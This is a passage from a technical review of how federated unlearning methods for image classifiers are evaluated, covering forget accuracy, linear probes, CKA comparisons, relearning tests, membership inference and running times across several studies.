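| FedCARE | 38.8% | 71.6% | 24.8% |
| BFU | 0% | 0% | 0% |

FedEraser and FedRecovery use stored training history, PUF reverses the departing client's update, and FedDNI adds noise. BFU treats the parameters as a probability distribution and subtracts the effect of the forgotten data from it.

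The six methods from FedEraser to FedQUIT are closer together on this harder request than when an ordinary client leaves. Their spread falls from 5.1 to 4.5 points on blood cells, from 6.9 to 3.9 on abdominal CT, and from 6.0 to 4.7 on colon tissue. For these six, the figures don't support the researchers' claim that the harder request widens the spread among methods that preserve accuracy. Only FedCARE and BFU are clearly separate from the group.

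BFU's 0% is odd, because even a model that gave every picture the same retained label would get some right. Either the runs failed, or the model labelled every picture as the class it was supposed to forget.

### Clusters in the hidden layers

*Lethe* found clusters in the hidden layers of otherwise accurate models, and they are visible in plots of blood-cell features. The plots use t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane and keeps similar ones close together. These models had lost the label for the removed class but still separated its cells from the rest.

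Such a cluster doesn't have to be left over from training on the class. A network that has learned to distinguish cars, ships and cats can probably separate trucks from them even if it never trained on trucks. *Lethe* offers only plots, which can't show whether the cluster is tighter than it would be after retraining without the class.

A linear probe gives a number to compare. The tester freezes the hidden layers, trains a new last layer on all the classes, including the removed one, and measures how well it recognises that class. Gao and colleagues did this after removing one class. The outputs of all the models below except the original had a forget accuracy of 0.2% or less:

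| Accuracy of the probe on the removed class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% |
| Ascent with training on retained data | 67.1% | 67.2% |

SCRUB trains the model to disagree with the original on the forget class and to agree with it on everything else.

On CIFAR-10, a probe recovered the class with accuracy 15 points higher after unlearning with random labels than after retraining without the class, which is good evidence that a trace remained. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model scored higher than every other model, including the original, although it had never seen the class. A probe accuracy of 79% is therefore suspicious only if the retrained model scores clearly lower.

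Gao and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They want methods that leave less in the hidden layers than retraining does, and they propose tying each class's output weights to the average features of that class. One such model had a probe accuracy of only 31% on CIFAR-10, though its ordinary forget accuracy rose to 13%. It is not obvious that this is better forgetting. If the aim is to behave as though the class had never been in the data, features that other classes support should stay. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* makes this argument for departing clients, and defines what a removal should take out as

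$$I(\Phi; D_F \mid D_R)$$

This is the information that the forget set $D_F$ provides about the parameters $\Phi$ once the retained data $D_R$ are known. It excludes features that the network could have learned from the retained data, such as wheels from images of cars.

### How much retrained models differ

One retrained model is a weak yardstick, because another run might have turned out differently. Yong and colleagues trained ten models without the class and compared features with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two models' features for the same pictures, with the average subtracted from each column, then

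$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The score is 1 when pictures that have similar features in one model also have similar features in the other, and close to 0 when the two models' features are unrelated. On pictures of the removed class, pairs of retrained CIFAR-10 models scored between 0.78 and 0.84. All seven unlearning methods scored below that range, with the best at 0.63.

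A probe alone would have missed one of these cases. After SCRUB, the probe recognised 46% of the removed class, almost the same as the 45% after retraining, but SCRUB's CKA with the retrained models was only 0.52. Yong and colleagues' probe also recognised far less of the removed class in retrained models than the 77% Gao and colleagues reported, although both used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Results from different probes are evidently not comparable.

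*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) uses CKA for a simpler check on ImageNet. After a successful removal, the model's features should resemble the retrained model's more than the original's.

All three of these studies trained their models on one machine. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a vertical federated system, in which the clients hold different parts of the same examples. Two clients each had half of every picture and sent their features to a third party, which held the labels. The third party in such a system receives the hidden features during normal operation, so it could run a probe on them.

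The probe only had to separate the removed class from the rest. On chest X-rays, boundary unlearning, which shifts the border between classes, reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0%, yet the probe was still right 94.7% of the time, 15.4 points more than after retraining. On CIFAR-10, extending unlearning to twenty epochs reduced the excess to 0.6 points but left accuracy on the retained classes at 22%, compared with 90% after retraining.

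When Yu and colleagues removed randomly chosen images instead of a class, the probe did no better than guessing for any method, so probes cannot check sample removal. Yu and colleagues leave federations whose clients hold different examples, like those in *Lethe*, to future work. The hidden-layer evidence for such federations is mostly plots.

### How quickly the model relearns the class

Another test is to train the corrected model on the class again and measure how fast the class recovers. In *Lethe*, three epochs restored the class on blood cells, even in the retrained reference. The researchers explain that removal resets the last layer but leaves the features intact. That can't fully explain the retrained model's recovery, because that model never learned features from the class. Its recovery more likely shows that features learned from other blood cells also suit the missing type.

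Quick relearning alone therefore doesn't show that a method left traces. The unlearned model has to relearn faster than retrained models given the same pictures and settings, and the test needs enough retrained models to measure how much their relearning speed varies.

Yong and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned each model on five pictures of the removed class until it recognised 90% of that class's test pictures:

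| | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retained accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 0 of 3 | | |

Models treated with Selective Synaptic Dampening, from which Liu and colleagues derived their correction for inherited models, relearned the class in roughly two thirds of the time that retrained models took. Models treated with POUR-D, which works on the hidden features, took a third of the time. Both also kept much more of their accuracy on the other classes. The evidence is limited to three runs per method, but the ranges don't overlap.

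SCRUB's recovery in four or five epochs is misleading because its accuracy on the retained classes had dropped to zero by then, and a model that assigns every input to one class will recognise every example of that class. Amnesiac unlearning never recovered to 90%, although a probe could recognise 75% of the class from its features. The relearning and probe tests can disagree, so passing one is not enough to show that the class is gone.

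### Relearning without any pictures

These tests are awkward to run in a federation, where the server has no pictures and the clients should have deleted theirs. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, describe an audit that needs only the unlearned model and the name of the class:

1. The auditor draws random lists of numbers and feeds them to the last layer as if they were the features of pictures.
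2. For each retained class, the auditor keeps the lists that the model assigns to it most confidently, with their labels, and also the least confident ones, which lie near the borders between classes.
3. The auditor relabels the uncertain lists as the forget class.
4. The last layer trains on both groups while the hidden layers stay frozen.

Real pictures come in only afterwards, to measure how well the new last layer recognises the class. The relearning score combines the gain in forget accuracy, $R_f$, with $R_r$, which is 1 minus any loss of retained accuracy:

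$$RS = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}$$

A model that labels everything as the forget class gets a low score. The deciding measure is the difference between the unlearned model's score and the score of a model retrained without that class.

Dehghani and colleagues removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn from models trained on one machine. The audit raised forget accuracy in retrained models from zero to 33% on average using only random numbers, even though these models had never seen the class. The average was also 33% after SCRUB, but 95% after DELETE, another unlearning method. With these averages, the formula gives about 0.49 for retraining and 0.96 for DELETE. The excess of 0.47 is strong evidence that DELETE had mainly disconnected the class.

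A federation's server could run the audit without asking clients for anything, but it would need test pictures to score the result and a retrained model to compare it with. An operator could retrain once on a small version of the task to choose a method. That would provide some assurance about the method, but none about the model in use.

### Membership inference

Accuracy and probes concern what a model knows about a class. Membership inference concerns whether a particular picture was in the training data. *Lethe* uses a likelihood-ratio attack, which compares the model's confidence $s$ on a picture $z$ with the confidence of other models, some trained with that picture and some without:

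$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(s \mid z \text{ in training})}{p(s \mid z \text{ not in training})}$$

A high ratio suggests that the picture was in the training data. The results below are areas under a curve (AUC), where 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

*Lethe*'s membership results for image classifiers concern departing clients, not classes. On blood cells, the AUC was 0.57 for FedRecovery, 0.56 for FedEraser and 0.55 for PUF and FedDNI, which the researchers interpreted as a remaining membership signal. They interpreted the 0.46 for FedQUIT and FedCARE as matching retraining. But 0.46 is about as far from 0.5 as 0.55 is. A score below 0.5 means that the forgotten pictures look less like training data than pictures the model was never trained on, which could also identify them.

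A stronger version of the attack, with eight reference models, scored 0.48 on the retrained model, 0.49 on FedQUIT and 0.51 on PUF and FedDNI. Only the scores for FedEraser and FedRecovery were still clearly higher, at 0.56 and 0.55. With false alarms limited to 1%, the attack identified no more than 2% of the forgotten pictures for any method.

For class removal, *Lethe* reports membership inference only on a different task, answering questions about medical images, where the forget class is one possible answer. The AUC for retrained models ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 across three collections, so 0.5 was not the right target. On radiology questions, the AUC was 0.55 for retraining, 0.57 for FedQUIT, 0.58 for pruning and 0.67 for FedCARE. FedCARE was the furthest from retraining on these questions, even though its forget accuracy was zero.

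Gao and colleagues do not test class removal with membership inference, because they consider it irrelevant to whether a model can recover a class. Membership inference still matters if the class is a person who wants to hide that their photographs were ever used. The attack must then compare that person's training photographs with new photographs of the same person. If the new photographs show other people, the attack may detect only that the model no longer recognizes the first person's face.

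### Distance and running time

*Lethe* also measures how far each model's parameters are from those of a model retrained with the same seed. For departing clients in the classification tasks, the distance was 0.48 for FedQUIT, 0.38 for PUF, and 0.35 for the original model, which had forgotten nothing. A small distance is therefore not evidence of forgetting when the removal changes little.

Most methods were much faster than retraining. The ranges cover the blood, CT, colon and retina collections:

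| | Times as fast as retraining |
|---|---|
| FedDNI | 80–107 |
| FUSED | 78–101 |
| BFU | 24–65 |
| FedRecovery | 15–39 |
| FedCARE | 30–33 |
| FedQUIT | 23–25 |
| Gradient ascent | 22–26 |
| FedEraser | 0.6–1.1 |

These times cover only the unlearning step, not the five recovery rounds. If a recovery round takes as long as a training round, the five add one thirtieth of the time needed for retraining, which takes 150 rounds. A method listed as 100 times as fast as retraining is then about 23 times as fast overall, and one listed as 24 times as fast is about 13 times as fast. The table lists no time for channel pruning, and several methods ran only on client removals.

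FedEraser is slow because it goes back through the training history. The server keeps the clients' old updates, and the remaining clients compute new ones from the corrected model. Each replayed update takes its direction from the new computation and its length from the old one:

$$\tilde U = \lVert U_{\text{old}}\rVert\,\frac{U_{\text{new}}}{\lVert U_{\text{new}}\rVert}$$

If the old update was (3, 4), with length 5, and the new one is (0, 1), the server applies (0, 5). Ng and colleagues cite a speed-up of up to four times for FedEraser, but *Lethe* reports that FedEraser was at best 1.1 times as fast as retraining and at worst took two thirds longer. The time saved depends on how many rounds the server replays and how long the clients train in each.

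*Lethe* didn't test FedEraser on class removal. Every client that held the class would have to recompute its updates without that class, and FedEraser would still scale the new updates to the lengths of the old ones, which came from training on the class.
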